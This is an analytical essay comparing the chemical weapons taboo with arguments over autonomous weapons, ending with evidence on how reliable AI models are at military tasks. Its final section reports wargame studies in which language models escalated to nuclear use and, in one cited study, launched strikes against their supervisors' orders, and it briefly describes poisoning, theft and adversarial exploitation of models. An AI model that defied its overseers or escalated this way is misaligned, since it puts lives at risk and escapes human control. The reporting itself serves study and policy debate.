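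The war in the Pacific is better evidence for a taboo. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been extremely effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, and that Japan could not have retaliated. The second claim is too strong, because Japan had gas and could have used more of it in China, and Germany might have retaliated in Europe. But the risk from Germany ended when it surrendered during the battle of Okinawa, and American forces still did not use gas there. They continued to burn Japanese soldiers in their caves with flamethrowers. Legro mentions this as a sign of how little logic the stigma had.

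*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of enlisted American troops in Hawaii. Up to 91% supported using chemical weapons against Japan, but 67% supported them only in retaliation, and just 24% wanted to use them first. The same distinction between retaliation and first use appears in the Geneva Protocol's reservations and in President Roosevelt's public promise in 1943 not to start a gas war. Troops who had breathed tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons, whereas Haldane expected familiarity to have the opposite effect.

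Price and Tannenwald also list Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as wars in which a major power could have used gas without facing retaliation in kind. These cases support their argument, but less than Price and Tannenwald suggest. American troops used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam, often to drive fighters out of tunnels, and the US government denied that the ban covered tear gas.

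The rival explanations are weakest at explaining why governments hide their use of gas. Iraq did not admit using it until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then said it supported the general rule and was exercising a right to defend its territory. A government that considered gas an ordinary weapon would have had no reason to hide its use. Even if a government denies using gas only because it fears sanctions, other governments would not threaten sanctions over a weapon they considered normal.

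The taboo has also never protected everyone equally. Italy claimed that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans in 1988 that they saw the matter differently because they lived on "a civilized continent". War on the Rocks, an American online security magazine, published the criticism that governments react more strongly when the victims are Western and that attacks elsewhere often go unpunished. The pattern is real, although the non-Western victims were also the least able to defend themselves or retaliate.

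On this evidence, fear of retaliation and gas's limited value against prepared troops explain most of the restraint in individual wars. The taboo better explains why armies never made gas a routine weapon and why governments kept strengthening the ban after others had broken it.

### A definition that covers future chemicals

The 1993 convention went much further than the Geneva Protocol. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them, even in retaliation, and it allows no reservations to its articles. The United States and Russia agreed to destroy their chemical stocks while several other states still had theirs, which is hard to explain if they depended on those stocks for their security. But both also had nuclear weapons, so giving up chemical ones was a smaller sacrifice than it looked. Allison and colleagues cite research by Michael Horowitz and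 Vipin Narang showing that states lose interest in chemical and biological weapons after they acquire nuclear ones.

Drafters in 1993 also avoided the mistake of 1899, when delegates had banned a particular kind of shell. The convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, whose chemical action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

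Under the rule, a water company may store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when an air force fills a bomb with it. A laboratory may keep a small amount of sarin, a nerve agent, to test gas masks, but not a warehouse full, because the tests don't require that much.

The convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, but these mainly determine what members must declare and what inspectors may check. An unlisted chemical is still illegal as a weapon. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Members added Novichoks to the schedules only in 2019, but using one as a poison was already illegal. Because the definition does not depend on a list, a chemist can't escape the ban by inventing a new molecule, even one that is more precise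 or less deadly.

A ban based on intended use covers new chemicals as they are developed, but intent is harder to establish than the identity of a chemical. A factory that makes pesticides may have much of the equipment and some of the ingredients needed for nerve agents. Inspectors have to infer its purpose from quantities, records, customers and the design of the plant, and a government that plans to cheat will prepare an innocent explanation.

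### What inspectors add

The convention made the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague responsible for checking compliance. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and OPCW inspectors visit the sites and watch the weapons being destroyed. By July 2023, when the United States finished, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared. That was eleven years after the final deadline of 2012, but neither the United States nor any other member used the delay as a reason to abandon the goal.

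Destroying chemical weapons and the factories that made them helps the ban last by making it hard to rearm. A government that wanted chemical weapons again would have to rebuild the factories, train troops and hide all of it from inspectors, whereas one that changes its mind about landmines can buy or make them fairly quickly, as Poland and Finland plan to do. The convention lets members withdraw with 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests, but few armies now have chemical weapons ready to use when the notice period ends.

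In August 2013, a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, noted that the attack moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties in the war had not. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Price argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo, since both sides denied responsibility and the outcry was so wide.

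He was too optimistic about what would follow. The Syrian government had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme, and it went on using chlorine and sometimes sarin for years. Russia protected it in the UN Security Council. In 2018 OPCW members authorised the organisation to name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights after OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force. These measures established who had broken the law, but too late to protect the victims. Syria still denied everything, and no other government cited its example as a reason to leave the convention.

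### Tear gas in the trenches of Ukraine

The convention's rule on riot-control agents is under more pressure. Police in most countries may use tear gas on crowds, because law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but members promise not to use riot-control agents "as a method of warfare". The stricter rule for soldiers makes sense because tear gas in war often helps to kill, by driving soldiers out of cover and into gunfire. Troops who can't identify a gas may also assume it is lethal and reply with something deadlier, as Pershing feared. The United States still reserves the right to use riot-control agents in some defensive situations, such as rescue missions and attacks in which the enemy hides behind civilians.

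Both sides in the war in Ukraine accuse each other of breaking this rule. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), the OPCW confirmed in 2024 that somebody had used CS, a common tear gas, there. In November 2026 Ukraine published a 79-page investigation of one attack from September 2024, which it blamed on Russian troops. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) explains that a drone dropped the gas grenade, and that Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series of attacks.

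*Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. Ukraine, not the OPCW, concluded that Russia was responsible. Russia's envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia has also made accusations against Ukraine. *Russia awaits the OPCW's reaction to Ukraine's violations* (Aleshin, July 2026), a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, relayed a claim that Ukrainian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in January and April.

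Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 Russian chemical attacks, according to the news agency UNN's *Ukraine has submitted the results of its investigation* (2026). This is one side's count, but if even a tenth of those attacks took place, commanders are using tear gas routinely. The gas has military value for forces with drones and grenades because it drives soldiers out of trenches. Fear of retaliation doesn't restrain its use, since Ukraine has no declared chemical arsenal.

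The taboo has had a mixed effect. Russia denies the attacks, and 34 countries and the European Union have called on it to stop, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). But tear gas does not horrify people as sarin does. Allison and colleagues expect little public aversion to its use against enemy soldiers, because people know it as a police weapon. A government can therefore break this part of the ban many times with modest political consequences, and each unpunished attack makes troops on both sides less sure which chemicals are forbidden.

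### Drugs that put people to sleep

People often asked Haldane why chemists couldn't invent a gas that would put enemies comfortably to sleep. He answered that such substances existed, but a small dose did nothing and a large one killed. An anaesthetist can adjust the dose for one patient, which nobody can do for a crowd.

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, and stormed the building. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the aerosol and the lack of prompt medical care. Russia treated the operation as law enforcement, and the convention did not specify which chemicals police may use for that purpose. In 2021 its members decided, over Russia's opposition, that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law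 enforcement.

People object to these drugs partly because the dose that stuns is too close to the dose that kills. If chemists found a drug with a wide gap between the two, police forces would have a better case for using it, and some governments would probably ask to reopen the 2021 decision. The drug would still be banned on the battlefield, because the convention's definition of a toxic chemical includes those that only incapacitate people temporarily.

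## Do the arguments from principle survive better machines?

The ban on poison gas does not depend on how many people gas kills. Opponents of autonomous weapons want an argument that does not depend on casualty figures either, and philosophers and lawyers have offered several. To test these arguments, suppose engineers build a machine that never mistakes a civilian for a fighter and always recognises when someone is wounded or surrendering. Anyone who still objects to using it in battle needs a reason other than its mistakes.

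In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns separates "can they do it?" from "should they do it?". Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, had raised the issue at the UN in 2013 as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. The imaginary machine settles most of the first question, but not the part about proportionality. Heyns points out that a target's military value changes during a battle, and that the law relies on the judgement of a reasonable commander. A machine that recognised everyone correctly could still accept too many civilian deaths. This objection is also about reliability, but this kind of reliability would be harder to test because competent officers disagree about the right answer.

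### Killing without a human decision

The philosopher Peter Asaro set out an influential argument from dignity in 2012. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Nobody may kill in war unless a person has deliberated about whether the killing is justified.
2. An algorithm's calculation is not deliberation.
3. People who may kill only after deliberating cannot hand that power to something that cannot deliberate.
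4. A death that a machine decides on is therefore arbitrary and denies the victim respect, even if the victim was a lawful target.

Heyns supports the first step with a comparison from criminal law. Human rights lawyers widely reject laws that require the death penalty for everyone who commits a certain crime, because a judge should consider the particular case. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board. Heyns thinks such laws and autonomous weapons share a fault, which is that somebody decides in advance, about a hypothetical situation, that a category of people may die.

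He also wants to preserve the chance of mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a crippled Allied bomber and escorted it to safety, although he could have shot it down and earned a medal. A machine that used all the force the law allows would have fired.

In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow (2016), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, accepts that robots might identify lawful targets more reliably than people do in a restricted area, against ships, tanks or aircraft. His objection to using them starts from Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers must treat even an enemy they are trying to kill as a person, which requires some relationship between the two. Sparrow argues that if a robot does the killing, nobody has that relationship with the victim.

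Sparrow sees a difficulty with this. Unless the robot is a moral agent, we can just as well call it a tool and say that the officer who launched it did the killing. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away does not know whom it will kill either. Sparrow therefore relies on a second argument, that custom partly determines what counts as respect. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead. Sparrow thinks most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats the victim like vermin, and that this shared feeling is enough to make the act disrespectful.

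### Is death by artillery any more dignified?

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, wrote on the ICRC's blog in 2018 that opponents of autonomous weapons use "dignity" to end discussions without explaining what it means. She considered two meanings. If dignity comes from our ability to make our own choices, every weapon violates it, because every weapon can end that ability. If it means that humans rank above other beings, then death from a virus is also an indignity, which seems absurd.

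The lawyer Dan Saxon raises a related problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016). He notes that Asaro thinks people deserve a valid reason before they are killed, but that the laws of war have never required soldiers to give one. Civilians who die in a lawful attack on a nearby target seldom learn the reason for it. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, replying to Sparrow in *Robots and Respect* (2016), call the moral distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory".

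Rosert and Sauer answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that the law of war already depends on vague ideas, including "civilian", proportionality and unnecessary suffering. That is a fair reply to the complaint that nobody has defined dignity, but it does not answer Pop's main point, because anyone relying on a vague idea must still give some reason for treating an autonomous weapon differently from a howitzer.

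Heyns answers that the howitzer has a crew, who might hold their fire. He admits that most targets in modern war have no real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity, but says soldiers have never lost that hope completely. This argument depends on technology more than it appears to. A programmer could tell a machine to spare crippled bombers, and people depart from the rules out of anger as well as mercy. Whether removing people would lead to more deaths or fewer is a factual question.

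The demand for deliberation does survive better machines, since perfect recognition is still not deliberation. But Heyns applies it less strictly than the phrase "death by algorithm" suggests. He describes a weapon that enters a building, finds a particular enemy commander, and leaves the civilians around him unharmed. He thinks this could be acceptable, because a human chose the target and the weapon strikes soon afterwards in a confined space. He objects to the absence of a human decision, so he can accept a machine that fires the shot.

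Sparrow's argument from custom also survives better machines, but it lasts only as long as the custom. People became more repelled by gas as armies went without it. Autonomous drones are already in use in Ukraine, and if they become a familiar part of war, people may stop seeing them as a special insult.

### Rosert and Sauer's case for putting dignity first

Rosert and Sauer knew most of these objections in 2019 and still wanted campaigners to put the argument from human dignity first. They attribute the focus on civilians to the earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. That focus spread to diplomacy, where the CCW's expert group listed ten possible guiding principles in August 2018, of which five were legal and none mentioned human dignity.

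The two authors agree that present machines cannot tell civilians from fighters, and they doubt that foreseeable ones will. Their first objection to relying on this failing is moral, since it leaves soldiers unprotected. Even writers who appeal to dignity often have civilians in mind, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

Their second complaint is strategic. Opponents of a ban already use the argument's possible "expiration date" to draw campaigners into disputes about hypothetical technology. Even if the argument succeeds, it may produce only a rule that confines the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the high seas.

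They then answer three objections to their own proposal:

- **It sets morality against law.** They reply that the two overlap, but that translating dignity into legal terms invites legal disputes and hides the moral point.
- **Dead is dead, whoever decides.** They say it matters to the victim, whom the machine has reduced to a data point. It matters even more to the society that does the killing, because none of its soldiers would bear the moral burden.
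- **The CCW deals with the law of war, where dignity counts for little.** They reply that other UN bodies, including the General Assembly, take dignity seriously, and that the talks may have to leave the CCW anyway.

The point about society is the stronger part of the second reply because it concerns people who are still alive. It is also a prediction about how they would behave, and it applies to some extent to any killing from a distance.

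A harder problem is deciding which weapons the principle covers. Rosert and Sauer say the concern is not about systems already in service, such as the Israeli Harpy, which finds and attacks radars without human supervision. But radars and tanks can have people in or near them. If letting a machine decide that a person will die violates dignity, that should be true for a radar crew as well as an infantryman. Campaigners who exempt such weapons may have good reasons other than dignity, such as predictability or the need for a treaty that governments will sign.

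The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey had already doubted that dignity was a strong enough objection on its own. She concluded that autonomous weapons violate dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too, and that opponents would be wiser to combine several kinds of objection. Rosert and Sauer quote her concession that an appeal to dignity "evokes a strong visceral response" and could help a campaign.

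Sharkey's advice protects a campaign if one argument fails. But a government can single out the argument that technology has weakened and ignore the others, as Lithuania did when it cited better self-destruct mechanisms as a reason for leaving the cluster munitions treaty.

### Who answers for the deaths?

An earlier argument of Sparrow's does not use dignity as a premise. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI correctly recognizes that they have surrendered, but kills them because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or to frighten other troops. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime.

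Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. He considers three candidates:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army about the risk. If the machine learns from experience, they also can't predict or control what it will do.
- **The commander** accepted a risk by sending the machine, as with artillery that may miss. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.
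- **The machine** can be responsible only if people can punish it, and damaging or switching it off is punishment only if it can suffer in a way that matters morally.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow compares the machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear the blame.

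The law can still assign responsibility. A state could make the commander liable for whatever the weapon does, or pay the victims itself. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would owe compensation for the harm their autonomous weapons cause. Sparrow thinks it unjust to punish officers for acts they did not control. That is a good objection to prison sentences but a weak one to compensation from the state. It is also fair to hold a commander responsible for deciding to use a weapon with a known record. But the law cannot provide a person who chose to kill these particular prisoners and can tell their families why.

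Better machines could first open the responsibility gap and later close it. A simple weapon leaves no gap, because its user is responsible for what it does. The gap opens as machines begin to make their own choices. It would close again if they became persons who could bear blame, but Sparrow notes that losing them in battle would then be as bad as losing soldiers, which would defeat much of the purpose of sending them. By 2016 he conceded that the argument probably needs a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons will have.

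Perfect recognition would not save the prisoners in Sparrow's example, because the machine recognised them and killed them anyway. But if the machine also never broke the law, there would be no crime. Somebody would still have to answer for the lawful deaths, and the officer who ordered the attack could do so in much the same way as an artillery commander does. The argument therefore depends mostly on the possibility that machines will break the law.

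### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two further arguments in 2015. The first was that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules for a computer to follow. The second, which they designed to hold even if the first was wrong, was that a machine that always did the right thing would still not do it for the right reasons, because it would have no reasons of its own.

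They compare the machine to a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnic group. Even if he obeyed every order and attacked only lawful targets, many people would think it wrong to send him if someone else could go.

The comparison is inexact because the racist has bad reasons, whereas a machine without reasons is closer to a bullet. If the machine is a tool, the reasons that count are the commander's. The three philosophers can answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet, selects its target. But they say other considerations can outweigh their objection. This is consistent with Jenkins and Purves's reply to Sparrow a year later, which suggested that choosing autonomous weapons over soldiers is compatible with respect if it would spare civilians.

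Their argument about rules depended more on the technology of the time. A British commission on drones concluded in 2014 that engineers could not program autonomous ground weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions. Its chair has since asked, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, whether engineers could train an AI to apply moral constraints. Today's models learn from examples, so nobody has to write down all the rules of moral judgement first. This does not show that the models judge well, but it removes one reason to think they never could.

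### The Martens clause and public opinion

Campaigners can also make a legal case for a ban on moral grounds, using the Martens clause. The clause first appeared in a convention on land warfare at the 1899 Hague conference, which also banned bombing from balloons. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it to end a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Under its modern form, where no treaty covers a case, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

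Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. In a 2018 report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch describes three readings. On the narrowest, the clause only reminds states that an act is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. Another reading treats humanity and public conscience as independent legal standards, so a weapon that violates either is already illegal. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, using humanity and public conscience to interpret other rules when those are in doubt. In *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, Docherty (2018) told the CCW for Human Rights Watch that the clause at least obliges states to consider morality when they assess new technology.

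The group makes several different kinds of claim under the principles of humanity. It argues that machines cannot weigh proportionality in unforeseen situations, which better machines might disprove. It also argues that machines feel no compassion and have no instinctive reluctance to kill, which would still be true even if they recognised people perfectly. Finally, it argues that machines would not respect dignity even if they protected human life adequately, which again raises the problem of how they differ from other weapons.

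Campaigners cite polls as evidence of public conscience. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% of Americans opposed the trend towards using fully autonomous weapons. A 2018 YouGov poll found that 71% of Germans were against handing control of weapons to AI. An international Ipsos poll, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots publicised in 2019, put opposition at 61%.

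These figures don't show how many people would object to the imaginary machine. Someone may oppose a "trend" because they expect the weapons to malfunction. In the Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of opponents said one reason was that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. This is better evidence of objections on principle, although respondents could give more than one reason and did not have to choose between the principle and civilian lives.

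Opinions also vary with circumstances. In survey experiments that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. A principle gives little protection in an arms race if people abandon it when an enemy has the weapon.

Human Rights Watch agrees that polls are not enough, because the wording of a question affects the answers and respondents may not have thought about the morality. It therefore adds the views of experts and governments. But most of the experts it cites signed letters or issued statements against the weapons. Arkin and the lawyers who oppose a ban are experts too, and the number of signatures is little evidence of what experts who didn't sign believe.

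Governments may agree on a phrase without agreeing on its meaning. Human Rights Watch reported an emerging consensus at the CCW in April 2018, where almost every state that spoke stressed human control over force. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) found that the Chinese writers it studied also stress human control, but under the leadership of the Communist Party. They prefer ethical frameworks based on national sovereignty to universal ones, and use ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security. A Chinese official and a human rights lawyer could both demand human control while disagreeing about who should exercise it and why.

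The best defense of the clause is that it has helped to produce a ban before. Diplomats and campaigners called blinding lasers abhorrent to the conscience of humanity before states banned them. But they could point to a distinctive injury. A missile from an autonomous aircraft wounds people the same way as one from a piloted aircraft, so the appeal to conscience has to rest entirely on how the target was chosen.

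### What if a ban costs civilian lives?

The imaginary machine also supports the case against categorical limits. If it never attacks a civilian by mistake and soldiers do, some civilians will die because an army chose not to use it. Anyone who defends a categorical limit on principle has to justify those deaths.

Kahn accepts that killing soldiers by machine may express contempt for them, but he thinks protecting civilian lives matters more. He distinguishes basic from non-basic dignity. An act violates basic dignity if it seriously damages a person's ability to direct their own life, as torture and slavery do. Kahn thinks failing to protect civilians also violates basic dignity. He regards contempt for a soldier who would die anyway as probably a lesser violation, because it takes nothing more from the soldier. Since preventing violations of basic dignity has priority, he thinks the duty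 to use the more accurate machine can hold even if using it insults the soldiers it kills.

Kahn admits that he states this ranking "rather dogmatically". An opponent could reply that he has assumed his conclusion by treating the machine's insult to an enemy soldier as minor. But the opponent would then have to tell a civilian's family that sparing the soldier this insult mattered more than the civilian's life, and few people would easily accept that.

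Heyns responds to the problem by pointing out that human rights law prohibits torture even where it might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even where it might stop a terrorist attack. A society may therefore accept some additional deaths to protect other values. The comparison with torture is weaker than it looks, because torture inflicts terrible harm on a person who would otherwise be spared it. In Kahn's example, the enemy soldiers face a lethal attack whichever force the army sends.

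In his second reply, Heyns considers long-term effects rather than single attacks. If machines do the killing for decades, he expects people to have less reason to prevent wars and fears they will lose control over the use of force as a whole. These harms could outweigh the lives that more accurate weapons save. But this is a prediction about consequences, and better machines would not show whether it is true.

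Sparrow objects to judging machines by comparison with soldiers. An officer who kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Because the law requires soldiers never to attack civilians deliberately or negligently, Sparrow thinks it wrong to use a machine that will predictably do so, even if it does so less often than they do. He also rejects the defence that civilians would choose the machine, because people who prefer drones to a brutal army are choosing between two threats that others have imposed on them and so do not consent freely. The first argument is strong against any machine that armies are likely to have soon, but it does not apply to the imaginary machine that makes no such mistakes.

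### A machine that could judge morally

Suppose the imaginary machine could not only recognise people correctly but also understand why killing matters, weigh reasons, feel something like reluctance and accept blame. Human Rights Watch says that no machine could experience emotions, however sophisticated, and Heyns says that machines by their nature can never understand the importance of life. These forecasts about all future machines may be right, but a limit that depends on them could fail if machines improve, as could a limit that depends on machines never learning to tell a farmer from a fighter.

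| Objection | The machine recognises everyone correctly | It can also judge morally |
|---|---|---|
| It kills civilians by mistake | Fails | Fails |
| It cannot weigh proportionality | Remains | Fails if it judges well |
| Nobody deliberated about the death | Remains | Remains only if the deliberation must be human |
| Sending it expresses contempt | Remains while people see it that way | Probably weaker |
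| Nobody can answer for its crimes | Remains if it might commit any | Fails if the machine can bear blame |
| It does not act for the right reasons | Remains | Fails |
| People stop exercising judgement | Remains | Remains |

It would be hard to know whether engineers had built such a machine. A model trained on moral philosophy can explain why killing matters without caring about it, so its answers alone may not show whether it cares. Governments that wanted to use the machine would have a strong incentive to accept its explanation as proof.

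Heyns would refuse even if the machine's decisions passed for a human's. He imagines a computer whose court rulings lawyers cannot tell from a human judge's, and believes people would still not accept justice from it. That position is reasonable if the computer only imitates judgement, but if it really judges, he needs some reason why only humans may do so. Pop suspects that the reason would be little more than a preference for our own species. A possible political answer is that people may want to make their society's gravest decisions themselves, just as they might reject rule by a wise foreign king.

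Saxon's argument is close to this. He worries about how autonomous weapons affect the living, and does not think that using them is in itself an offence against dignity. People develop judgement by making serious decisions and reflecting on them. As machines speed up war, commanders will have less time to think and fewer chances to intervene, and he believes they will gradually lose the ability to do either. A better machine makes this loss worse, because people have less reason to question it.

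His concern also covers software that only advises. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2025) holds that militaries should treat decision-support systems as "active participants" in decisions, not passive tools. Heyns adds that the power to override a machine is not real control if nobody has time to use it.

Saxon's argument therefore covers some systems that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss, and it would still hold if machines improved. But it gives no reason to forbid any one weapon, since a navy could use autonomous missile defences for years without its officers losing the ability to think for themselves. The argument supports limits on how much commanders delegate and how fast they must act, but leaves open where those limits should be.

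## How reliable are current models at military tasks, and who uses the evidence?

The machines that armies can actually buy make mistakes, and people use the word "unreliable" for at least four different faults:

- A system can get a fact wrong, such as the purpose of a building.
- It can fail in conditions unlike those in its training data.
- An enemy can deceive it or tamper with it.
- It can pursue a goal that nobody set, or an assigned goal by means that nobody authorised.

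AI progress tends to reduce factual errors quickly and failures in unfamiliar conditions more slowly. It helps much less against enemies, who also get better tools. It can make unauthorised action more dangerous, because a more capable system can do more before anyone stops it.

Most recent studies test language models, which are used for reading, advising and planning, rather than the small vision programs that steer drones. With exceptions such as Vals AI's targeting test, these studies are therefore better evidence about decision support than about weapons.

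### Factual errors

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 hard factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions that a model gets right, separately from a "hallucination rate", which measures guessing:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

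A model that admits ignorance whenever it doesn't know the answer scores 0%. Among the leading models in autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59%, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Astra second for accuracy.

The model that knows the most can also make the most false statements. The firm publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the other figures, it gives a rough estimate of how two leading models would handle 1,000 questions:

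| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 585 | 45 | 370 |

Claude answers more questions correctly than Gemini but makes almost five times as many false statements. An analyst with time to check every answer might prefer Claude, but Gemini would be safer for a system that acts on answers without checking them.

Accuracy is improving fast. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). About a year later the top net score was 54, after the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. Guessing depends more on how developers train a model to handle uncertainty, and they have limited reason to discourage it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that accuracy counts for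 10% of the firm's overall ranking and avoiding guesses for 5%.

None of the questions involves choosing a target, so a good score would not show that a model can tell a school from a barracks. The results matter more for software that summarises intelligence, because an officer who approves a strike may mistake a guess in the summary for a fact. Errors also build up when one program's output feeds another. If three programs in a row are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right about 86% of the time.

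Some errors come from the data rather than the model. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians were near a target from mobile phone signals. It did not account for people whose phones were off or children who had no phones. This mistake always makes an attack look less harmful than it is, and a more capable model would repeat it if given the same data.

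### Unfamiliar conditions and enemies

In 2021, Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, gave an example of the second fault. An experimental targeting program had learned to find a single missile seen at an angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

More varied training data would correct that fault, and fewer situations are completely new to larger models. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry, go further and write that the neural networks behind today's models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. That claim is too strong, because models now do well on research-level physics. But physics problems contain the information needed to solve them, and a camera image of smoke may not give a model enough to work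 with. Armies also change their vehicles, camouflage and tactics during a war, so new conditions keep appearing after testing ends.

Enemies deliberately look for such gaps. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has described a test in which US Marines tried to reach a camera system trained to detect people walking. All of them got there undetected, some by somersaulting, two by hiding under a cardboard box, and one by dressing up as a tree.

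A modern vision model would probably spot the box, but a system can be good at a task and still be easy to fool. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the program. An amateur then learned its strategy and beat KataGo. Developers added defences, but researchers found new attacks that defeated them. KataGo was superhuman only against opponents who played normally, and an army cannot expect its enemies to stick to familiar tactics.

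Military use of commercial models gives an enemy more ways to attack. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that an enemy could plant false material in the public data a model learns from, or steal the model itself. An enemy with a copy could practise deceiving the model in private for as long as it liked.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested how models behave as national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers in a crisis over an issue such as territory, resources or an alliance.

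Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

The table shows how often each model reached the most serious levels, as a share of its appearances in the games.

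| | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, while Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing.

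GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against the other models and crossed the nuclear threshold in one of six appearances. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and crossed the threshold in all eight. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the story, because he built deadlines into particular scenarios.

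These are small numbers from an artificial game in which nobody died and the rules rewarded winning. Payne compared the results with the historical record, not with people playing the same game. The companies have since replaced all three models.

But earlier studies found similar behaviour in older models. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise two of them in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated simulated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models, found that better reasoning did not solve the problem, and saw models launch nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Payne also cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models acted more aggressively than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United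 States and China.

More capable models might not escalate less, and might even escalate more, because escalation can help a model win these games. Claude won most of its games by escalating further than its opponents expected, and GPT-5.2 lost when it showed restraint.

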